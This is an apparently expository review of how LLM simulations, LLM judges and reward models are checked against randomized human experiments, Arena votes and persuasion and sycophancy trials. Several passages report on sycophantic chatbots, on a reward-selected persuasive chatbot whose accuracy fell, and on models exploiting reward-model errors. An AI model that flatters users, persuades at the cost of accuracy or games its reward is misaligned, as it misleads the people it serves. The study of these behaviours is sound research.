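Researchers often validate a simulation by testing whether its effect is equivalent to the human one. In the usual test, the simulation passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lies within a chosen margin. Shao and colleagues point out that a prediction of exactly zero also passes whenever the human effect is small and precisely measured.

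With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while a prediction of zero passed on 72. The prediction of zero also passed on 42 of GPT-4's 58. A simulation that ignored the treatment but was as noisy as GPT-4 would have passed about 61 times. The number of passes is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments.

The other 16 passes are better evidence because they came from comparisons where a prediction of zero failed, and the noisy simulation that ignored the treatment would have produced only about 1.6 such passes. Shao and colleagues conclude that evaluators should check whether a prediction of zero would pass before running any simulation. This check requires only the human estimate, its standard error and the margin.

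Agreement about statistical significance should also be compared with always predicting the most common result. Of the 156 human effects, 93 were not significant, so always predicting "not significant" is right 60% of the time. GPT-4 was right 58% or 71% of the time, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the standard errors of its predictions.

### From surveys to the field

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the 70 survey experiments, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The working paper had found lower accuracy for field trials than for surveys. A simulated respondent always reads the message and answers at once, much like a person in a survey, whereas a pharmacy customer may ignore the text message, or intend to get the vaccine and never go.

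Noise probably also explains some of the drop. Interventions in one megastudy share an aim and often differ less than the treatments in unrelated survey experiments, so their estimated effects have a lower reliability ratio, which lowers the observed correlation. A lower correlation on megastudies therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is worse at predicting effects on behaviour than effects on opinions.

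*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested language models' predictions for field experiments in economics. *The AI interviewer*, a study of language models as interviewers, cites the accuracy of these predictions as about 78% across 276 experiments. It also cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions matter to anyone who wants to use a signal to choose different outputs for different people.

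A language model's success on a single study can be misleading. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the effects in one large experiment on emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a test on 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations predicted individual answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

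### Training on past experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict individual responses. In experiments it had not seen in training, the model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before training.

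A model can predict the distribution of answers well without predicting the treatment effect well, and vice versa. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement in the control group and 46% agree after reading a message. A model that predicts 41% in both groups is off by an average of 3 points but misses the whole effect. A model that predicts 50% and 56% is off by 10 points in each group but gets the effect exactly right. An evaluator therefore has to score the differences between groups separately, as in the tests of statistical realism described earlier. SocSci210 makes this possible because it records the experimental conditions as well as the answers.

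### A newer model, and a belief that barely moved

Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of the two experiments the model simulated had 4,003 American participants. The treatment group read that 79% of Americans think people in the US should try to fight global warming. The researchers gave the model each participant's earlier answers and had it simulate that person both with and without the message.

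| Outcome (standard deviations) | Effect on people | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak up about climate change | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Beliefs about what other Americans think and do | 0.351 | 0.065 |

The simulation passed the equivalence test for intentions, but a prediction of zero would have passed too. The message had a clear effect on people's beliefs, and the simulated effect was less than a fifth as large. GPT-4 usually overestimates effects instead, so halving every language model's predictions would not be a safe correction. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise the result on beliefs after seeing the data, although the gap is far larger than sampling error.

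The model did capture who would change most. The more people had underestimated support for climate action, the more they raised their estimates, and the simulated respondents showed nearly the same pattern (a slope of −0.162, against −0.182 for people). A signal can therefore capture differences between people while badly underestimating the average effect.

In a second, exploratory test, Shao and colleagues simulated five-person discussions in which each member starts with different facts. Adding an AI facilitator had led human groups to mention 2.9 more facts on average. Groups simulated with Sonnet mentioned only 1.0 more, partly because they already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator and so could have gained at most 2.8. A simulation can therefore understate an intervention's effect when the simulated people already do the task nearly perfectly without it.

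### When the treatment changes the simulated person

In a real trial, random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulation only partly achieves this, even when it shows both versions to the "same" person. A prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" leaves most of the person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in the conversation, including the treatment.

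Their example compares two health coaches, one of whom discusses exercise in more technical terms. The technical conversation suggests a serious athlete, so the model may answer as one, while the general conversation suggests somebody less active. If athletes are harder to please, the comparison mixes the effect of the coach with the difference between the two kinds of people.

This can reverse an effect, as in the following invented example. Suppose half of real users are athletes, and the technical coach raises the share of satisfied users by 10 percentage points among both athletes and non-athletes.

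| | Technical coach | General coach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes satisfied | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| Others satisfied | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| Real trial (half athletes in each group) | 65% | 55% | +10 points |
| Simulation (80% athletes with the technical coach, 20% with the general one) | 56% | 64% | −8 points |

The simulated difference is the real effect of 10 points plus a bias of (0.8 − 0.2) × (−30) = −18 points, where −30 is the difference in satisfaction between athletes and others. Simulating more conversations would estimate the −8 more precisely. In general, a language model's average answer for a person with stated characteristics L under treatment a is

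sum over x of (mean outcome for a person of type x under a) × P(x given a and L)

P(x given a and L) is the same for both treatments in a randomized trial, but it can differ between them when a language model simulates the trial. The resulting bias may inflate, shrink or reverse the estimated effect. The confounding resembles that in the editor's log of headlines, except that the language model creates it while answering.

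Nobody can observe the full imagined person, so Lin, Yun and colleagues look for the problem with negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not change, such as the person's race or citizenship. They ask these questions after each version and compare the distributions of answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. If 50% of simulated people say they are Democrats after one version and 30% do after the other, and the rest say they are Republicans, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

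The researchers simulated opinion surveys with leading statements, and conversations in which an assistant praised or criticised a book or film. Answers to the negative controls differed between versions for most models, but two smaller, older models showed little difference in the film conversations. Some controls were imperfect because a leading statement could change a real person's stated ideology or answers to related survey questions, so some of the measured shift might also occur in people. Changes in race or citizenship are harder to explain this way.

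Their remedy is to ask the simulated people in both versions about further characteristics, pick one version's answers at random with equal probability, and add them to the person's description in both versions. Repeating this usually reduced the differences, and the estimated effects levelled off after several rounds. But adding general characteristics such as region, income and education sometimes made the problem worse at first. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome helped more. The experiments had no human trial to compare with, so a stable estimate may still be wrong.

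### A test against real shoppers

Gui and Toubia had found a similar problem in simulated shopping and compared the result with people. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised the price in the prompt, the model also gave higher figures for a competing product's price and for what the customer had paid last time, which made a high price less unusual in the simulation.

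In a survey of about 1,000 Americans with randomly assigned prices, purchases fell as prices rose, but in the simulation they first rose and then fell. Stating the competing product's price did not solve the problem. In one example, the simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, because mentioning the other price gave it too much influence on their choices.

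Gui and Toubia had more success when their prompt explained that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, and every other model they tried also improved. Training the model on results from other product categories cut the error to 13 points, or 11 if both the training and test prompts described the randomization.

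The description of the experiment may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. In the headline tests, Claude models were also more accurate when asked to predict readers' behaviour than when asked which headline they themselves would click. Either way, the results favour asking a judge to forecast the outcome of a described experiment over asking it to play a participant.

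### Predictions as covariates

A less ambitious use of language models keeps the human trial and uses predictions to make its estimate more precise. By chance, one group in a trial may contain more people who would have done well anyway. Analysts have long corrected for this with characteristics recorded before treatment, called covariates, and a language model's prediction for each person can be one more covariate:

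adjusted effect = difference in mean outcomes − b × difference in mean predictions

Here b is the slope of outcomes on predictions within the groups. Suppose the treated group did 5 points better than the control group, but its predictions were 4 points higher on average, and b is 0.5. The adjusted effect is 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points. Even if the predictions are bad, this estimate has only a small bias that disappears as the trial grows, because randomization makes the expected difference in mean predictions zero.

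Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, show that the adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes within each group. Useless predictions get a slope near zero and have almost no effect. Some other methods in effect fix the slope b at 1. If predictions and outcomes have equal variance, a fixed slope of 1 multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − ρ), making the estimate less precise whenever ρ is below 0.5. With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 0.91 for the fitted slope and 1.4 for the fixed one.

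Using predictions to fill in missing human outcomes is far riskier than using them as covariates. Arbour and colleagues analysed two trials that compared opt-in with opt-out choices, using GPT-5.4 predictions based on each person's answers to about 500 earlier questions. The real effect on choosing green energy was +0.25, but the estimate became −0.20 when predictions filled in each person's outcome under the condition they weren't assigned. For organ donation, the estimate went from +0.04 to −0.28. With equal groups, this method averages the real difference and the simulated effect, so the simulated effects must have been about −0.64 and −0.60. Using the same predictions as covariates left both original estimates unchanged and made them slightly more precise.

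Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, report three more cases. They used GPT-4o mini. In a study of reoffending, it had predicted that none of the defendants would be arrested again, so they showed it pairs of defendants, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each defendant. The table gives the gains from both papers as equivalent increases in sample size, calculated for Arbour and colleagues from the reported reductions in variance.

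| Trial | Sample | Gain from predictions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green energy choice | 600 people | 16% | No adjustment |
| Organ donation choice | 600 people | 2% | No adjustment |
| Hillstrom's men's email | 42,613 customers | 1% | No adjustment |
| New search ranking | 5,000 users | 1% | Adjustment for past purchases or similar conversions |
| Open access and citations, *Science* | 393 papers | nearly 50% | Adjustment for four basic covariates |
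| Judges and reoffending | 1,003 defendants | none | Adjustment for recorded covariates |
| Algebra course | 19,053 students | 3% | Adjustment for recorded covariates |

The largest gain came from using text in the citation trial, which randomly made some papers free to read. Its original covariates were little more than the type of paper and the numbers of authors and pages. GPT-4o mini converted the papers' abstracts, which the original analysis could not use, into numbers by comparing them for likely citations and for ten qualities such as writing and impact. Lowe and colleagues found gains in all five journals they analysed, with the largest in *Science*.

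The language model added little where good numerical covariates already existed. In the Hillstrom email data, a simple regression on customers' purchase history reduced the variance by 2.9%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.4. In the search experiment, past conversions alone reduced it by 15.5%, and adding the language model's predictions raised this to 16.4%.

The guarantee holds only if the predictions don't depend on who got the treatment. The papers in the citation trial date from 2007, so GPT-4o mini could have learned in training how often other researchers later cited them. If free access raised those citations, the prediction would contain part of the effect, and adjusting for the prediction would remove that part from the estimate. Lowe and colleagues found that the ten quality scores helped more than the direct citation forecast, which makes such leakage less likely but doesn't rule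 it out.

These gains are also weak evidence that a signal can be used to choose between outputs. Precision improves when predictions distinguish between people in the same group, but choosing an output requires predicting the difference between groups correctly. In the green energy trial, the predictions correlated at 0.37 with people's choices within groups but implied an effect with the wrong sign. A reward model that gives everyone the same score for a message would not improve precision, even if it ranked messages perfectly.

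*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends this approach to planning trials. Its software helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

### Which trials can test a reward signal

A trial can test a reward signal only if the signal can score both versions. It can do this for the flu messages and most TESS texts. A gym programme is a month-long schedule of reminders and payments, so a language model can score only a description of it, and the score may depend on how the description is worded. Many of the campaign ads are videos, and a transcript leaves out the pictures and music. In a government letter, the layout and the sender's name may matter as much as the wording.

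Several of the trials used to test predictions as covariates would be useless for testing reward models. In the citation trial, a paper has the same text whether or not it is free, so a model that reads only the text must give it the same reward in both arms. The study of reoffending compares judges rather than texts that a model could score. Hillstrom's data do not contain the emails, so a model would have no text to read.

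Many trials also compare a message with no message. A simulated person can answer without having read anything, but a reward model that scores text has nothing to score for the control group. It can still be tested on comparisons between messages, and the 22 flu messages form 231 pairs. Comparing messages directly also avoids the sampling error they share when each is compared with the same control group.

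The reward model's score also has to be relevant to the outcome the trial measures. A model trained on which chatbot answers people prefer may rate a polite, detailed reminder above a blunt one, even if the blunt one gets more people vaccinated. The megastudy could measure that disagreement, but the disagreement would not mean that the model had failed to learn what its raters liked.

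## Can randomized comparisons of chatbot answers serve as a benchmark?

Reward models for chatbots usually learn from people's choices between two answers, so the most direct way to test them is with a new set of these choices. The best-known public source is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where anyone can compare language models for free. Researchers can use its votes to test whether a reward model predicts which answer people prefer, but not to learn how an answer affected the person who read it, which only a few trials have measured.

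### What chance decides on Arena

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can pick either answer, declare a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform draws the two models, so visitors can't choose a favourite or judge a model by its reputation.

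Arena picks the models in each pair at random, but some are more likely to be picked than others. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026) describes the rules as of April 30, 2026. Public models typically have equal chances, except that new and leading models have higher ones. Arena says it favours the best models to improve the user experience. At least 20% of pairs contain only public models, and the rest can include one unreleased model that a developer is testing under a code name. Arena reweights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling when it fits its Bradley-Terry scores. This reweighting does not correct for visitors' choices of what prompts to write and whether to vote.

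The votes therefore estimate how often Arena's voters prefer one model's answer to another's on the prompts they write. As with whole headlines, this preference reflects everything that differs between the answers, including content, length and style. But an Upworthy reader decided whether to click after seeing one version, whereas an Arena visitor votes after reading both answers, so the vote doesn't show what the visitor would have done after reading only one.

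Who votes may depend on the answers. If people are more likely to vote after seeing an answer they like, the people who vote on one pair of models will differ from those who vote on another. Voters may also change over time, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that their standards have risen. If people apply a higher standard equally to both answers, the main result should be more "both are bad" votes.

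Arena publishes only part of its data. The two main releases cover June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. The later one, still the newest in September 2026, contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, with the full conversations, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) combines the 128,317 English-language votes from both releases. Voters picked a winner in about 69% of these, called a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. The answer on the right had almost no advantage, so Arena's voters don't share the order bias of LLM judges.

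### Adjusting votes for style

Analysts try to separate style from content by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A over B = (strength of A − strength of B) + b × (length of A − length of B) + similar terms for other features

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that b is 0.39 when length is measured in standard deviations on a log scale. Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer. Length then explains 0.39 of the 0.41, and the two chatbots would win almost equal shares of the votes if their answers were equally long.

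The full model has 13 style features and a factual accuracy score from 0 to 10, which an LLM judge assigns. For a user with average tastes, an answer that scores 7 beats an otherwise identical one that scores 3 in 73% of choices. An answer that scores 10 beats one that scores 7 in only 57%, slightly less than the 60% for an answer that is one standard deviation longer. Tastes vary a lot. Adding a table gives an answer a 54% chance of winning with the average user, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without it. A reward model that gives the same answer the same score for every user can't match both groups' preferences.

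These estimates are adjusted correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the length or the tables. Fradkin and colleagues have to assume that users' tastes are unrelated to the prompts they write and to the features of the answers they see. The judge's accuracy scores may also be wrong in different ways for different models, as in the earlier customer-support example. And adjusting for length is appropriate only if length is a matter of style. If the longer answer includes a step the user needs, subtracting the effect of length removes part of what makes the answer better.

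### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

A reward model may predict votes on existing answers and still be a poor guide for training. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) by training chatbots with different reward models and asking people to compare the chatbots' answers. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and coding tasks, with 32 answers to each.

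They selected nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, and used each one to train the same chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1:

1. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from Arena.
2. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its favourite answer to each prompt became the "chosen" one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
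3. The researchers trained one copy of the chatbot on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning.
4. For six days in September 2024, Arena showed visitors random pairs from a group made up of these chatbots and a few unmodified ones, and collected 12,190 votes.

The nine trained chatbots differed only in the reward model used to train them, and voters were randomly assigned the pairs they saw. Apart from noise, differences in the chatbots' final scores therefore come from the choice of reward model. The table compares those scores with each reward model's pair accuracy on the hard prompts and its rank correlation, both from PPE. Rank correlation measures how well the reward model reproduced the voters' ranking of the 20 chatbots.

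| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
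| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

On Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The best trained chatbot scored 44 points above the worst, so it would be expected to beat it 56% of the time. The best one also scored 38 points above the original chatbot, compared with 50 points above the original for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Four of the nine trained chatbots scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error of about 9 points per score.

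Pair accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the final score. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for the benchmark, which rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model's accuracy by its weaker categories of prompts. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any kind of prompt on which its reward model is weak. Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones was a weaker predictor.

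Rank correlation had almost no relation to the outcome of training. The Skywork Gemma model ranked the 20 chatbots nearly perfectly but had the lowest pair accuracy of the nine reward models, and training with it brought no gain. A reward model can rank chatbots well by averaging thousands of unreliable choices, whereas DPO learns from individual choices between answers by the same chatbot. Such answers can vary a lot in quality. In the data of Fradkin and colleagues, only 9% of the variance in accuracy scores is between models, and the rest is among answers from the same model. In a post about the benchmark *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that rank correlation may be the better measure for judges that compare whole models.

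RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because all nine reward models were near the top of that benchmark, where small differences may mean little.

With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The correlation between pair accuracy and final score in the table is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which four of the benchmark's authors had helped develop. The researchers also tried seven measures on seven categories of votes. If all 49 combinations were useless and unrelated to each other, at least one would reach 0.77 by chance about 30% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation than that figure suggests, because the combinations overlap and accuracy did well across the vote categories.

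The result also comes from one small chatbot and one training method. Frick and colleagues note that training methods in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers may be more likely to exploit a reward model's errors, and may need different measures.

### Which attributes move the score

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show which features of an answer it rewards. Comparing its average scores for long and short answers can mislead, because the long answers may differ in other ways. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing one attribute and keeping everything else the same. The mean change in score then estimates that attribute's effect.

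The difficulty is that language models make other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos without being asked. To show the consequences, the researchers added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel and estimated the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review got these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
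| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives the vowel an estimated effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference comes from the typos. RATE rewrites twice and compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos because both have been through GPT-4o, and the estimated effect is zero. Across all the reviews, adding more typos pushed the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

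Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is unbiased under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the attribute. A rewriter that invented facts whenever it lengthened an answer, but not when it shortened one, would violate the first condition. The estimate would then combine the effect of length with the effect of the invented facts.

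For several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, so some of these models' reported bias towards long answers may come from the way people measured it. The reward model OffsetBias was meant to correct the length bias of an earlier model, but RATE shows a smaller improvement than a simple comparison does.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use rewritten pairs to search for unwanted preferences. They use rewriters from three companies to guard against unwanted changes. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often scored answers higher when they had extra spaces between words. When users asked about events that never happened, adding false details to the answer raised its score by 2.5 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judges, preferred the version with false details only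 16% of the time.

RATE's rewrites show how an attribute such as length affects a reward model's score, but they don't show how it affects people's choices. A reward model that favours long answers may have learned a real preference of voters, and only human responses to the same change can show whether it favours length more than people do. An evaluator could show people the two rewrites from RATE in random order and compare their choices with the attribute's effect on the reward. This would isolate the attribute's effect on people, which Arena's votes on whole answers can't do.

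### Are votes a circular test?

Reward models learn from votes, so testing them on more votes may give them credit for copying voters' mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is longer. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which scores answers by their length. It agreed with 59.8% of votes on hard prompts, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the table achieved. But it was right only 46% of the time when distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, slightly worse than guessing.

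Developers can also optimize models directly for votes. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's rules allow developers to privately test several versions of a model before releasing one. The best version's score may be partly due to luck, so Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release.

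Still, a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from votes, and it will then mispredict votes on answers it has never seen. The PPE experiment was a harder test because each chatbot trained on its reward model's choices and could pick up that model's errors. Four of the nine chatbots failed to improve, which shows that a reward model can fail this test. Test votes can leak into training data, but Arena can keep collecting new ones.

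This reply justifies using votes only as a test of what people prefer. Votes, like clicks, can't show whether an answer helped the reader.

### Trials that measure more than approval

People's approval of a chatbot can fail to reflect how it affects them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 study, 53 people talked with a chatbot that shifted their moral judgments and with a control chatbot. They rated the two about equally likeable and convincing, although a modest difference could have gone undetected in a sample this small. Companies don't publish most of their tests on their own users, so the examples here come from researchers who recruited participants online.

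The largest one used a reward model as part of the treatment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and everyone rated the statement again. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. In later experiments, this reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots with or without it.

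| Chatbots | Extra change in belief from using the reward model |
|---|---|
| Two Llama 3.1 models, second experiment | +2.32 points |
| Commercial models, second experiment | −0.08 points (not significant) |
| Commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 points |

The reward model had therefore learned something that changed beliefs, at least for the Llama models. It raised the smaller Llama model's effect on people's beliefs from about 6 points to about 9. The gain was smaller for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice. With the Llama models, the share of accurate claims also fell by 2.22 percentage points, so a higher score from the reward model did not mean a better answer.

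The code and replication materials are public, and the design suits a test of other reward models. The experiment randomly assigned the language model, one of eight persuasion strategies, and whether the reward model was used. An evaluator could average a new model's scores over the conversations in each group, then compare the differences in score between groups with the differences in belief. Comparing individual conversations would be unreliable, because an open-minded person may both draw out better replies and be easier to persuade. If a reward model was trained to reward accuracy, its ranking of the groups might also differ from their ranking by persuasiveness for good reason. Telling one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

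In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured both approval and choices. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they were randomly assigned to decide right away or to talk first with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The share of arguments supporting the person's leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the sycophantic one.

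The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, while the sycophantic one had almost no effect (0.03). Yet people rated the sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful and were only 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Approval depended more on the underlying model. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o, although the two did not differ reliably in their effect on choices. A reward model could predict both approval results correctly and still be a poor guide to which change affected people's decisions more.

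An evaluator with the chatbots' replies could use this trial to test a reward model. The experiment had 60 standard opening messages, one for each combination of decision and leaning. The first replies to these messages don't depend on what participants wrote, so they allow a clean comparison of the two chatbots. But the evaluator would have to decide which effects are good. Greater agreement between people is not always an improvement, and only seven of the 30 tasks were classed as having an objectively correct answer. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

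A trial can have public data and still be unsuitable as a benchmark. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a trial, with public anonymized data, in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. The trial randomized the label above the chat, such as a warning about sycophancy, but everyone used the same chatbot. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on whether they felt in the right or meant to repair the relationship. As in the citation trial, a reward model that reads only the text of the answers would have nothing to compare.

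Loneliness and dependence take longer to measure. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 Americans were to have 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to have none. An evaluator could score the replies of all three chatbots, but there would be only three pairs of chatbots to compare, however many people took part.

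## When does a good score on an archive fail to carry over?

An archive shows how well a reward signal predicts the effects of past changes, most of them written by people who didn't know about the signal. Developers want to use the signal on future changes, and often to train the models that write those changes. A signal that scored well on the archive can then fail because the new changes work differently, or because a model trained on the signal exploits its errors. The score may also be inflated if the signal comes from a language model that was trained on the archive. Once a team relies on a signal, it may stop running the experiments that would reveal a failure.

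### New kinds of intervention

Suppose a news site calibrates an LLM judge on thousands of headline tests and then considers adding a photograph beside each headline. The judge takes only text as input, so it gives both versions the same score and predicts zero effect, regardless of how the photograph affects clicks. The falsification test described earlier can't detect this problem in advance because the old tests changed only the wording.

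Persson and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind. They fitted a calibration function to two old versions whose effect passed entirely through the score, then applied it to a new version that also affected the outcome directly. The estimate was 0.12 too high for the old effect of 0.30 and 0.14 too low for the new effect of 0.72. They say the calibration roughly works for the old comparison and fails for the new one, but the two errors are about the same size, and the old one is larger as a share of the true effect (40% against 19%). The reasoning about new interventions is sound, but this simulation adds little support to it.

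Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the calibrated effect can change when the new scores and characteristics have a different distribution from those in the archive. For each version, let TV be the total variation distance between the past and new distributions of scores and characteristics, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If every prediction lies between −B and B, then

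change in the calibrated effect ≤ 2B × (TV for the old version + TV for the new version)

The mean prediction for one version changes by the sum of each prediction multiplied by the change in its share of the data. No prediction is further than B from zero, and the absolute changes in the shares add up to 2 × TV, so the mean changes by at most 2B × TV. The effect is the difference between two such means, so it changes by at most the sum of their limits.

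Persson and colleagues calculated this limit for their split of the question-headline tests by date, with 333 early tests for calibration and 84 late ones for checking. The distances were 0.828 and 0.821. They set B to 1, the highest possible click rate, which gives a limit of 2 × (0.828 + 0.821) = 3.30, or 330 percentage points. Two click rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible error. The actual error was at most 0.013 points.

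The limit is loose partly because it allows absurd calibration functions, such as one that predicts a click rate of 100% for typical late headlines and −100% for typical early ones. Real predictions stay near 1% and change smoothly. If an evaluator assumed that all predictions lie between 0% and 5%, each mean could change by at most 0.05 × TV, and the limit would fall to 8.2 points, which is still about 70 times the average penalty on questions.

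The distance also counts differences that have no bearing on the effect, such as the shift in overall click rates mentioned earlier. Calendar week was one of the recorded characteristics, so splitting by date probably increases the distance regardless of how readers behave.

The small error is not strong evidence either. If the 84 late tests are as noisy as the rest, the effect measured on readers has a standard error of about 0.05 points, four times the reported error, so such a close match was partly luck. The late tests also compared questions with non-questions, like the early ones, so they showed only whether the calibration lasted and left its accuracy for a new kind of change untested. The limit on the error covers only a shift in scores and characteristics, so the error can exceed it if the relation between score and clicks changes.

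The evidence on new headline formats is better. Jung and An removed one format at a time from the training data. Leaving out headlines with digits lowered the embedding classifier's accuracy on such headlines by 2.1 points. Leaving out headlines with quotations lowered its accuracy on those by 2.8 points, which may be noise because only 325 test pairs contained one. Leaving out first-person headlines made no difference. None of the three omissions lowered the 8B click-rate model's accuracy by clearly more than noise. A signal can therefore stay nearly as accurate on an unfamiliar format when the site, audience and outcome stay the same.

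A change of setting may matter more. *Words that work* used a collection of headline tests to find features that might affect engagement, then checked some of them on 1,600 other A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Mentioning multimedia such as GIFs or videos significantly raised engagement in one domain and significantly lowered it in another. Social media posts are not usually randomized, so confounding may explain part of this reversal.

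The main remedy is a small pilot with people. Persson and colleagues choose its size by minimising

expected loss = n × c + N × ℓ × P(serious error)

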